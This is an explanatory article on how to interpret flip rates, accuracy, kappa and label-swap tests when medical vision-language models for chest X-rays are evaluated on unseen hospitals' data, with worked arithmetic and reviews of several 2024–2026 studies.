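# Out-of-distribution robustness of medical imaging models: how to interpret flip rates and accuracy collapse

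## How a diagnostic vision-language model is tested on an unseen hospital's images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text and returns either a text or a score for how well the two match. Medical VLMs learn from X-rays and scans and from radiologists' reports on them. They can then answer diagnostic questions, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Hospitals mostly use models that others trained on other hospitals' patients, so researchers test these models on images from new places. The test measures zero-shot transfer if the model has not been trained or tuned on any labels from the new dataset. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different hospital, scanner, population or labelling process.

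Most tests on an unseen hospital's images measure accuracy and the flip rate, which is how often an answer changes when the researcher rewords the question. Accuracy collapses when it falls to the level a constant or random answer would reach on the same test set. Even then, the model's scores, or its hidden states as read by a simple classifier (a linear probe), may still separate sick patients from healthy ones. A low flip rate can also be misleading, because a model that gives every patient the same answer never flips. Most of the published evidence concerns chest X-rays and yes/no questions, and it may not apply to other scans or to free-text reports.

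### Two ways of getting a diagnosis

A contrastive model has one encoder for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, and training pulls the embeddings of an X-ray and its own report together while pushing mismatched pairs apart. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, trained a model called CheXzero in this way on 377,110 chest X-rays, without disease labels. To get a diagnosis they write two short texts for each disease, for example "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) and "no atelectasis", and compare the image with both. If s₊ is the image's similarity to the first text and s₋ its similarity to the second, then

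p(present) = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋)) = sigmoid(s₊ − s₋), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Each disease is scored only against its own negation, so one patient can have several findings. The scoring rule does not depend on contrastive training, and *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) applies it to a model trained with a different method. That model's similarities are plain cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the "probability" always falls between 0.12 and 0.88. These scores are good enough for ranking patients, but a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of disease.

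The choice of texts affects the results. MedSigLIP, an encoder described in Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), averages the embeddings of several texts for each side. For pneumothorax, the negative texts are "no pneumothorax", "no acute cardiopulmonary process" and "normal study", and the only positive text is "apical pneumothorax". An image from a patient with pneumonia but no pneumothorax fits two of the three negative texts badly. Tiu and colleagues warn that their model may do poorly on terms that the training reports seldom use. They also needed labelled images from the CheXpert collection in California to choose among saved versions of the model and to set a cut-off for each disease. Their CheXpert results are therefore not strictly zero-shot, although the model never trained on disease labels.

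A generative model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MedGemma 4B, Google's open medical model, is of this type. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, describe the path from image to answer: an encoder turns the X-ray into 256 image tokens, and a language model of 34 layers processes them along with the question. It then assigns a score, called a logit, to every token that could come first in the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan keep only the scores for "yes" and "no":

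p(yes) = sigmoid(z_yes − z_no).

The logit margin is z_yes − z_no, and the answer is "yes" when it is above zero. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 for "yes", a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12, so the size of the margin measures how far the answer is from switching. Google's report instead scores the text that MedGemma generates by choosing the most likely token at each step. The two procedures agree when the first generated token is "yes" or "no", but may differ when it is another word.

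Researchers often adapt a generative model before testing it, and the usual low-compute method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Sadanandan and Behzadan add rank-16 adapters, with 4.38 million parameters in total, to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma and train them on 2,000 yes/no questions about X-rays from Boston. Testing the adapted model on Spanish X-rays is still zero-shot transfer, because the training used no Spanish labels.

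### The datasets

Seven collections of chest X-rays recur in this research.

- MIMIC-CXR comes from one hospital in Boston, in the United States. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, gathered 377,110 images of 65,379 patients. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) supplies 14 labels, which two language-processing tools extracted from the reports.
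- CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital in California. A rule-based program took the labels from the reports, but radiologists labelled the validation and test images, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.
- ChestX-ray14, from the National Institutes of Health in the United States, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and 14 labels mined from reports, as *Knowledge-enhanced visual-language pre-training on chest radiology images* describes it. It extends an eight-label version that Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, had built.
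- OpenI, from Indiana in the United States, pairs 7,470 images with 3,955 reports, and human annotators coded the findings. Some papers give 8,121 images, which is the number first collected, as *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* explains.
- PadChest comes from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, collected more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network labelled the rest.
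- VinDr-CXR holds 18,000 images from two hospitals in Vietnam. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, had 17 radiologists label the images themselves, with three independent readers for each training image and a consensus of five for each test image.
- SIIM-ACR poses a single question, whether the X-ray shows a pneumothorax. Google's report uses it both to test MedGemma as released and to fine-tune it.

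### Whether a dataset is really unseen

Calling a hospital's images "unseen" means the model was not trained on them, which is hard to check for current models. Google's MedGemma report discloses more than most. It lists the model's medical training sets by name and size, identifies MIMIC-CXR (231,483 examples) as the "only CXR-related dataset" among them, and labels CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and SIIM-ACR as out-of-distribution, which it defines as "data not seen during any model development stages."

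The same list, however, contains SLAKE and VQA-RAD, two sets of questions about radiology images, and 41,853 captioned medical images under the heading PMC (PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles). Journal articles print chest X-rays, including some from public collections. Medical data had a weight of only 2% when Google retrained the image encoder and 10% when it retrained the language model on images. The rest was the general-purpose mixture used to train the original models. In discussing general benchmarks, the report acknowledges that the contents of such a mixture are hard to determine, and that rising scores on older public benchmarks may partly reflect leaked test data. The out-of-distribution mark therefore rules out deliberate training on CheXpert or ChestX-ray14, but a stray image could still have entered through a journal figure or a web page. There is no evidence that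 this happened on any scale, and a few stray images without labels would probably change little.

The out-of-distribution label also applies to only one model. The report includes scores for Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 in rows with that label, but neither company has published a full list of its model's training data, so readers can't tell whether the label holds for these models. The label can become outdated as new data is released. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) added radiology reports to the CheXpert images, so a newer VLM may have trained on image-report pairs that weren't available to an older one.

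In-distribution test data can also overlap with the training data. The original split of VQA-RAD puts some images in both the training and test sets, so Google's team used a different split. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's Boston test, the 196 questions are new to the adapted model, but the images overlap with its training images. They note that this can raise in-distribution accuracy, which would make any drop at a new hospital look larger than it is. When researchers know which data a model was trained on, they can exclude it from tests on that data. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, left one image encoder out of their held-out OpenI results because it had already trained on OpenI.

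### What changes from one hospital to another

Bouaziz and colleagues say that hospitals differ in equipment, image acquisition, patient populations and reporting conventions. The prevalence of each disease also differs.

The most visible change is in the images themselves. About a third of the images in MIMIC-CXR are portable films taken from front to back, usually of patients too ill to stand, while all the films in VinDr-CXR are taken from back to front. The heart looks larger on a front-to-back film, and Bustos and colleagues warn that a model trained on too few of these films can mistake the effect for cardiomegaly, a truly enlarged heart. A model used to portable films might instead miss true cardiomegaly in VinDr-CXR's Vietnamese patients.

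Prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, can differ severalfold between hospitals. Pneumothorax appears in 2,793 of the 108,948 images in ChestX-ray8 (2.6%) and in 18 of the 3,000 test images in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset (0.6%). The VinDr-CXR test set has no cases of pulmonary oedema, so it cannot be used to measure what share of oedema cases a model finds.

The patients in MIMIC-CXR and VinDr-CXR differ in age and disease. Johnson and colleagues selected the MIMIC-CXR patients through an emergency department, and *RoentMod*, a study that uses the dataset's adult frontal images, reports a mean age of 56. In the VinDr-CXR test set, the median age, where known, is 32, and radiologists suspected tuberculosis in 5.5% of the images. Tuberculosis is not among the 14 MIMIC-CXR labels, so a model tuned on those labels could easily mistake the shadows of tuberculosis for pneumonia.

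The same label can mean different things in different datasets. Bustos and colleagues point out that pneumonia can't be diagnosed from an X-ray alone, because the diagnosis also depends on symptoms, laboratory tests and clinical judgement. The radiologists in Boston had a short summary of the patient's condition, but those who labelled VinDr-CXR had no clinical information, so their "pneumonia" labels are judgements about the image rather than the patient. Text mining also introduces errors. When Wang and colleagues checked their method against human annotations of OpenI reports, only 66% of the pneumonia labels it produced were correct. When the labelling program marks a finding in a MIMIC-CXR report as "uncertain", *RoentMod* counts it as absent, while *RTEX*, a system for ranking and captioning X-ray exams, counts it as present.

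The way a test set is labelled can change a model's score more than a change of hospital does. Google's report gives MedGemma 4B two F1 scores for the same five findings on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. F1 averages recall (the share of diseased patients found) with precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right). The model scores 88.9 on 1,532 images with labels reviewed by radiologists, excluding missing and uncertain labels. It scores 40.5 on 2,461 images with the original text-mined labels, counting missing and uncertain labels as negative. On CheXpert, a dataset from a California hospital, it scores 48.1, which is 41 points below the first Boston score but 8 points above the second. The two Boston sets also contain different images, so the labels may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, a drop in score at a new hospital is hard to interpret without knowing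 how both test sets were labelled.

### What the metrics count

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Recall is the share of patients with the disease for whom the model answers "yes", and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the model answers "no". The three are linked through prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

Balanced accuracy is the plain mean of recall and specificity, whatever the prevalence.

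A model that answers "yes" for every image scores 81% on a test set where 810 of 1,000 images show the disease, and 50% on a set with 500 positive and 500 negative images. Its accuracy drops by 31 points even though the model has not changed. Its recall is 1 and its specificity is 0 on both sets, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 on both, as it is for any model that always gives the same answer. Some real models behave almost this way. LLaVA-Rad, an open radiology VLM, answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test before they fine-tuned it.

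When a disease is rare, a model can score high accuracy by always answering "no". A model that never reports a pneumothorax is 99.4% accurate on the VinDr-CXR test set. On SIIM-ACR, MedGemma 4B as released reaches an accuracy of 85.9% and an F1 of 59.7. If that F1 refers to the positive class, the two figures imply that the model correctly finds a pneumothorax in about 10% of the images and errs on another 14%, so between 10% and 25% of the images are positive. Always answering "no" would then be 75% to 90% accurate, which could be higher or lower than the model's 85.9%.

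AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the yes/no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three sick patients have logit margins of 3, 4 and 5, and three healthy ones have margins of 1, 2 and 2.5. Every sick patient scores above every healthy one, so the AUROC is 1. But the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, so it answers "yes" for all six patients and its accuracy is 50%. A cut-off of 2.75 would classify all six correctly, but finding that value requires labelled patients from the new hospital.

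Calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its rate of correct answers. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence (Sadanandan and Behzadan use 15), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the answers in one bin average 94% confidence and 70% of them are right, the gap is 24 points. A low calibration error does not make a model useful. A model that always answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.81 has a calibration error of zero on the test set that is 81% positive and 0.31 on the balanced one.

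## What a flip rate implies by arithmetic alone

A flip test compares a model's answers only with each other, so a researcher can easily run it at a new hospital without labelled X-rays. For the same reason, a low flip rate is not enough to show that the model is reliable. Much of what a flip rate can mean follows from arithmetic, before anyone runs a model.

### Two rates under one name

Take N questions, each about one X-ray, and K rewordings (paraphrases) of every question. Let d(i, k) be 1 if the answer to paraphrase k of question i differs from the answer to the original wording, and 0 if the two match. Then

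pairwise flip rate = sum of all d(i, k) / (N × K)

any-flip rate = (number of questions with at least one d(i, k) = 1) / N.

If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, that question counts as 25% in the pairwise rate and 100% in the any-flip rate (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*). Published figures use both rates. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the any-flip rate, on the grounds that clinical use demands the same answer to every reasonable wording. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of 26,850 chest X-ray questions, also defines flip rate as the any-flip rate, but labels its main results table "per-paraphrase".

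The any-flip rate can be much higher than the flip rate for a single paraphrase. Suppose each of five paraphrases flips independently with probability 0.13, which is about the rate in that table for MedGemma 4B on Spanish X-rays. The chance that none of them flips is 0.87⁵, so the any-flip rate is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. With the same flip probability, the any-flip rate is 34% for three paraphrases and 43% for four. PSF-Med averages 2.7 paraphrases per question for its Boston images and 4.0 for its Spanish ones, so a model's any-flip rate could be several points higher on the Spanish images even if the model is just as stable on them.

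Flips across paraphrases are not independent, because the paraphrases all concern the same X-ray. The model's answer may flip on most wordings when its logit margin is near zero, while its answer on a clear case flips on none. If a fifth of the questions flip with probability 0.65 on each paraphrase and the rest never flip, the pairwise rate is still 13%, but the any-flip rate is only 20%. Without any assumption about how flips cluster, a pairwise rate of 13% over five paraphrases means the any-flip rate can be anywhere from 13% (the same 13% of questions flip on every paraphrase) to 65% (no question flips twice).

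Each paraphrase is also compared with the same original answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to five of six wordings, the original and five paraphrases, and "no" to the other. One of the five original-paraphrase pairs flips if the "no" is for a paraphrase, but all five flip if it is for the original. Comparing every wording with every other gives 5 disagreements among 15 pairs in both cases. When Sadanandan and Behzadan tried a symmetric count like this on 500 PSF-Med questions, it ranked the models in the same order as the any-flip rate.

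Some kinds of rewording cause more flips than others. In PSF-Med, swapping in a synonym changed 6–8% of answers, while subtly changing the framing changed 25–35%. This variation affects the chance of at least one flip less than the clustering of flips by patient does. Five independent paraphrases with flip probabilities of 7, 7, 7, 12 and 32% average 13%, and the chance of at least one flip is 52%, compared with 50% if each had a probability of 13%.

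### What a flip proves about errors

If a yes/no question has one right answer and rewording leaves it unchanged, a flipped pair contains exactly one wrong answer. Let f be the pairwise flip rate and b the share of pairs on which both answers are wrong. Each flipped pair has one error in two answers and each pair in b has two, so

mean error over the two wordings = b + f/2, which is at least f/2.

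A flip rate of 30% therefore means that at least 15% of the answers are wrong. This bound is the most reliable use of a flip rate at a new hospital, because it requires no labels from that hospital. The any-flip rate F gives a weaker bound. If a question's answer flips on any of its K paraphrases, at least one of the K + 1 wordings got a wrong answer, so the mean error over all the wordings is at least F/(K + 1). With five paraphrases, an any-flip rate of 50% means a mean error of at least 8.3%.

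Accuracy can differ between two wordings by at most the flip rate, because the gap is the difference between the share of answers that flip from right to wrong and the share that flip from wrong to right. With a flip rate of 10%, the original wording might be 85% accurate and the paraphrase 75%, or both might be 80% accurate because the flips cancel out. Equal accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model gives each patient the same answer under both wordings.

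This arithmetic assumes that the paraphrase means the same as the original. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" should get opposite answers, so a flip between them is correct. PSF-Med used a language model to keep only paraphrases that would have the same answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray, and a second language model agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs. If a share u of the pairs differ in meaning, flips on up to that share of pairs may be correct, and the bound falls from f/2 to (f − u)/2. For f = 13% and u = 3%, it falls from 6.5% to 5%.

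### Why a low flip rate proves nothing about accuracy

When the flip rate f is zero, the mean error equals b, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A model that always gives the same answer is the extreme case, with f = 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Some models do give the same answer to every image when asked about particular diseases. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open general-purpose VLM, about 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 432 without. They tried four prompt formats, including a bare question, a demand for a one-word answer and an instruction to act as a clinician. With every format, the model missed all 432 pneumothoraces and had a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Judged only by whether the format changed its answers, it would have seemed perfectly stable.

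Training for consistency can also make a model give the same answer to every question. Sadanandan and Behzadan first fine-tuned MedGemma 4B with a loss that measured only how far apart its yes/no probabilities were for two wordings of a question. This loss is zero when the probabilities match, even if the answer is wrong. The model learned to answer "yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a term that penalised wrong answers prevented the collapse.

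A low flip rate does not even require a fixed answer. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and answers "yes" with probability a, independently each time. A pair flips if the answers are "yes" then "no" or "no" then "yes", so

f = a(1 − a) + (1 − a)a = 2a(1 − a).

Suppose a model ignores the image and answers "yes" at random with probability a each time. Its flip rate is 0.50 at a = 0.5, 0.18 at a = 0.9 and 0.02 at a = 0.99. Its recall is a and its specificity is 1 − a, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5. If the model answered "yes" half the time at its home hospital and 90% of the time at a new one, its flip rate would fall by 32 percentage points with no change in balanced accuracy.

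The flip rate is also limited for models that do use the image, because every flipped pair contains one "yes" and one "no", and a model that rarely gives one of those answers can't flip often. If the share of "yes" answers is p under both wordings, f cannot exceed twice the smaller of p and 1 − p. For LLaVA-Rad, which answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions in the test described earlier, the ceiling is 21%. MedVLM-R1, a small medical model that Kale and Bajwa tested, answered "yes" to 83 of 6,048 questions and was 50.2% accurate on a set that was half positive. If it answered "yes" as rarely to reworded questions, its flip rate could not exceed 2.7%.

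A lower flip rate at a new site may mean only that the model's answers are split more unevenly between "yes" and "no". Comparing the share of "yes" answers across sites is the quickest check and, like the flip rate, requires no labels.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

Cohen's kappa builds this check into the measure. It compares the observed agreement, p_o = 1 − f, with the agreement p_e that two unrelated sets of answers would reach if they had the same shares of "yes". With shares p₁ and p₂ for the two wordings,

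p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the answers always agree and both "yes" and "no" occur, and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. For the random model with a = 0.9, p_o and p_e are both 0.82, so kappa is 0 despite the low flip rate. For a constant answer, p_o and p_e are both 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

Kappa depends on which shares are used to calculate p_e. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the same formula to test whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures, but it calculates p_e from each observer's accuracy, whereas a flip test uses the share of "yes" answers. On a test set that is half positive, a model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 0.5 under both wordings. Calculating p_e from accuracy then gives a p_e of 0.5 and a kappa of 1, which is a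 perfect score for a model that ignores the images. The paper restricts the method to observers whose accuracy is neither at chance nor perfect.

Kappa falls when one answer dominates, even if the flip rate stays the same. With 10 flips in 1,000 pairs, kappa is 0.98 if half the answers are "yes", but 0.49 if only 1% are. A good model should seldom answer "yes" where the disease is rare, so its kappa can drop at a new hospital simply because fewer patients there are ill. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report an extreme case in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. Three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals, and kappa was 0.042 even though the observed agreement was 0.842. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*,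 warn that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies, and the same caution applies to two hospitals with different prevalence.

Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, which came to 0.881 for the same trials. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets p_e to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. In a flip test, this brings back the original problem, because a constant answer gets an AC1 of 1 and the random model with a = 0.9 gets (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78. Another alternative, PABAK, fixes p_e at 0.5, so it equals 1 − 2f, which is the flip rate rescaled.

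Statisticians disagree about whether kappa needs such a repair. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model of chance and cannot simply replace kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who hold that high reliability is hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population, whatever the measure. Their view suits flip tests better. When almost every answer is "no", a low kappa means that the test set contains too few "yes" answers to show whether the model can tell patients apart, but it does not prove that the model is unstable.

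A model that ignores the image can still have a kappa of 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever the question names cardiomegaly and "no" whenever it names pneumothorax. With equal numbers of both questions, half the answers are "yes", no answer flips, and kappa over the whole set is 1. If half the patients asked about each disease have it, the model's balanced accuracy is 0.5. Computing kappa separately for each disease would reveal the problem, because the model gives the same answer every time within each disease, which leaves kappa undefined.

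### Flips that should happen

To show that an answer depends on the patient, a researcher has to change the image in a way that should change the answer. Kale and Bajwa keep the question fixed and alter the X-ray in two ways. One is a mild change, such as a rotation of up to 2° or a 5% shift in brightness, which should leave the answer alone. The other replaces the X-ray with one from a different patient who has the opposite label for the disease in question, taken from the same view. Their score is

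grounding = P(flip after opposite-label swap) − P(flip after mild change).

A perfect model scores 1. The f/2 bound holds for the mild changes as well as for rewording, because neither changes the right answer.

However, a model can get a positive score without any diagnostic skill. Two patients differ in much more than one disease, so a model that responds to body size or exposure would flip on many swaps and on few mild changes. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding a second swap, to another patient with the same label. Among questions the model answered correctly, they subtract the flip rate under same-label swaps from the flip rate under opposite-label swaps.

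If the original answer was right, the model should keep it after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap. Each question has one replacement X-ray with the disease and one without, so the opposite-label flip rate minus the same-label flip rate equals recall + specificity − 1 on the replacement X-rays, or 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. This difference is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, and on average 0 for one that answers at random. Mistral-Small-4-119B, a general-purpose model, changed 15.0% of its correct answers under opposite-label swaps and 13.6% under same-label swaps. Some of its answers changed with the image, but the difference of 1.4 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

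PSF-Med (Sadanandan and Behzadan) swaps in a random patient without regard to the label, which makes the flip rate harder to interpret. If a share π of patients has the disease, a perfect model should change its answer on 2π(1 − π) of random swaps, which is 50% when half the patients are ill and about 4% when 2% are. A model that answers "yes" at random with probability π changes its answer equally often.

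Even with opposite labels, a changed answer may be wrong. The arithmetic is the reverse of that for rewording: if the answer stays the same, exactly one of the two is right, and if it changes, both are right or both are wrong. Let C be the share of pairs with both right and W the share with both wrong. The flip rate is C + W, and the accuracy over both images is

accuracy = C + (1 − C − W)/2 = 1/2 + (C − W)/2.

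Only C counts in the model's favour, and an increase in W can cancel it.

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, report C and C + W separately for models that detect harmful memes. This task is outside medicine but has the same structure. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL to reason about how picture and caption combine. On pairs where changing the picture reversed the correct label, the model's flip rate rose from 18.5% to 30.9%, but the share of pairs with both answers right rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%. The share with both wrong therefore grew from 2.2% to 10.3%. By the formula above, accuracy over these pairs fell from about 57% to 55%, even though both reported measures improved.

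### Two models at two hospitals

A made-up example shows how these measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Two models each read 1,000 X-rays from their home hospital and 1,000 from an external one, answering one question in two wordings for each X-ray. The disease is present in 500 of the home patients and 100 of the external patients. For simplicity, each model has the same recall and specificity under both wordings.

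| Model and site | "Yes" answers | Flip rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 500 | 10.0% | 85.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B, home | 500 | 14.0% | 84.0% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| A, external | 260 | 12.0% | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| B, external | 20 | 3.8% | 88.4% | 0.50 | 0.03 |

At the external hospital, model A flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. Model B flags 2 of the sick patients and 18 of the healthy ones, which is 2% of each group. Under the second wording, model B again flags 20 patients, but only one of them was flagged under the first wording, so 38 answers flip, 19 in each direction.

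A hospital that chose by flip rate would choose model B, whose rate is 10 points lower than at its original site, while A's is 2 points higher. B is also more accurate, because nine in ten patients are healthy, but it misses 98 of the 100 sick patients. The f/2 bound guarantees only that at least 1.9% of B's answers are wrong, while the actual figure is 11.6%.

Balanced accuracy shows the failure directly but requires labels. Kappa and the count of "yes" answers can be computed without labels, and both would alert the hospital, but neither would prove that B had failed. If only 2% of the external patients had the disease, a model that output "yes" for 20 of them might be right about every patient.

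An opposite-label swap would distinguish A from B. If each model keeps its external recall and specificity, and its errors on the two patients in a pair are independent, A gets both patients right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both wrong in 4%. For B, both figures are 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2%.

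## Tests across datasets: what is lost at an unseen site

Before today's VLMs, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*). Accuracy was often lower at these hospitals than at those that had supplied training images. The networks could also identify which hospital an image came from.

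A model can appear to diagnose disease when it is only recognising the hospital. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1% at the second. If the model gives every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low score, its AUROC on the pooled images is 0.78. Its AUROC within either hospital is 0.5, and it would do no better than chance at a third.

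Studies from 2024 to 2026 have run similar tests on VLMs and their image encoders. They agree that performance often falls on unfamiliar data, but some reveal much more about the cause than others.

### From one X-ray collection to another

In August 2026, Bouaziz and colleagues published two cross-dataset tests. In the first, which involved no text, they trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on the labels of ChestX-ray14 and tested it on CheXpert, using seven findings that both collections label. They did not use CheXpert labels for training or for deciding when to stop. Only the starting weights varied. Some came from training on labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet), and others from training on chest X-rays without labels, using a self-supervised method called BYOL.

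When Bouaziz and colleagues froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on top, the AUROC on CheXpert was 0.82 starting from ImageNet weights and 0.87 starting from BYOL weights. When they also trained the last block of the network, the figures were 0.85 and 0.88. The networks and labels were identical, so this is a fair comparison of starting weights, but each figure is a single value without any spread from repeated runs, and they do not claim statistical significance. They also give no AUROC for the same classifiers on ChestX-ray14, so readers cannot calculate how much it fell at the California site.

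Other results in the same paper are much worse and harder to believe. CheXzero and CXR-CLIP, two contrastive models tested as released, averaged 0.56 and 0.58 on five CheXpert findings, although Tiu and colleagues had reported expert-level detection with CheXzero on CheXpert. A supplementary table puts thirteen image networks between 0.48 and 0.51 on CheXpert's full set of labels. One of them is a ResNet-18, which reached 0.82 to 0.88 in the main test. Bouaziz and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two tables because the label sets differ. But a different label set would probably not bring all thirteen networks down to chance. Misaligned labels or some other fault in the procedure seems more likely. A mistake in converting image files can have the same effect.

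In their second test, they measured how well a model could match X-rays with reports. They trained an image encoder together with BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, on X-ray and report pairs from PadChest. For each test image, they ranked every candidate text by similarity and counted how often the image's own text ranked first, in the top five, or in the top ten. PadChest had 15,000 candidates and OpenI, the external collection, had 6,800, so a random ranking would put the right text first for 0.007% of PadChest images and 0.015% of OpenI images.

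From the ImageNet start, the model ranked the right text first for 0.15% of PadChest images and 0.06% of OpenI images, a fall from about 22 times chance to 4 times chance. From the BYOL start, it fell from about 10 times chance to 1.4 times. The model therefore lost most of its advantage over chance at the new site, but its accuracy was already very low on PadChest, where it failed for more than 998 images in 1,000. If each OpenI entry served once as a query, 0.06% is four images, which is too few to support any ranking of the two starts. A second table in the paper reports a top-ten rate of 1.3% for an OpenI pool of the same size, about six times the rate in the main table, but does not name the model.

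The scoring lowers these rates because it counts a miss when the model picks an identical text filed under another patient. Several OpenI images can share one report, and many PadChest texts repeat a template word for word. Bouaziz and colleagues define a fairer count that would accept any equivalent text, but they had not kept the records needed to compute it. They conclude only that the exact pairing learned from PadChest transfers weakly to OpenI. A model could fail at this pairing and still recognise a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in both datasets.

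### Whether the source can be read from the representation

In the same study, Bouaziz and colleagues return to Zech and colleagues' finding that networks can recognise which hospital an image came from. OpenI has no verified hospital labels, so Bouaziz's team used two fields, "site_parent" and "site_folder", taken from the folders that hold the processed image files. A folder might correspond to a hospital, a scanner or just a batch uploaded on the same day, so they use the term "source-proxy leakage" rather than "site leakage".

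The researchers froze the image encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the folder from the embedding. No patient or study had images in both the training and test sets. The probe succeeded, so the embeddings contain information about the folder. The paper shows the probe's accuracy only as points on a chart. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without the size of each folder, because if one folder held 90% of the images, a probe that always predicted that folder would be 90% accurate.

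A successful probe shows that the folder information is present, but the diagnosis may not depend on it. Bouaziz and colleagues came closer to testing dependence by trying to remove that information. Instance normalisation, which rescales each image's features to a common mean and spread, reduced the probe's accuracy most and also harmed diagnosis most. Training the encoder to make the probe fail had an intermediate effect on both, and CORAL, which matches the correlations among features across datasets, had the smallest. Diagnosis might have worsened because the encoder had been using the folder information as a shortcut, but it might equally have worsened because these methods erased signs of disease along with signs of the folder.

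The transfer from ChestX-ray14 to CheXpert raised the same difficulty. For this transfer, they tried a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that a second classifier cannot use to tell the two collections apart. AUROC on CheXpert rose early in training, then fell as they put more weight on hiding the source. If a disease is more common in one collection, any feature that helps predict the disease also helps predict the collection, so removing all information about the source also removes some information about the disease.

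### Shifts inside a single dataset

Moving a model to a new hospital changes the scanners, patients and labels all at once. Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024), in *SURE-VQA*, avoid this by splitting existing datasets so that a known attribute differs between the training and test data. They create seven shifts this way, none of which is a change of hospital. The datasets contain questions about medical images and are SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-rays), OVQA (orthopaedic images) and MIMIC-CXR-VQA (the Boston X-rays).

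They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med 1.5, a medical VLM, and LLaVA 1.6, a related general-purpose model. Besides training all the weights, they tried LoRA, prompt tuning (which trains a few artificial tokens added before the input) and (IA)³ (which trains factors that rescale the model's internal activations). Gemma, a language model from Google, marked answers to closed-ended questions right or wrong and gave answers to open-ended ones one to five stars. Five people also rated 100 open-ended answers from each dataset. Gemma's grades agreed with theirs better than word-matching scores did on SLAKE and OVQA, but slightly worse on MIMIC-CXR-VQA.

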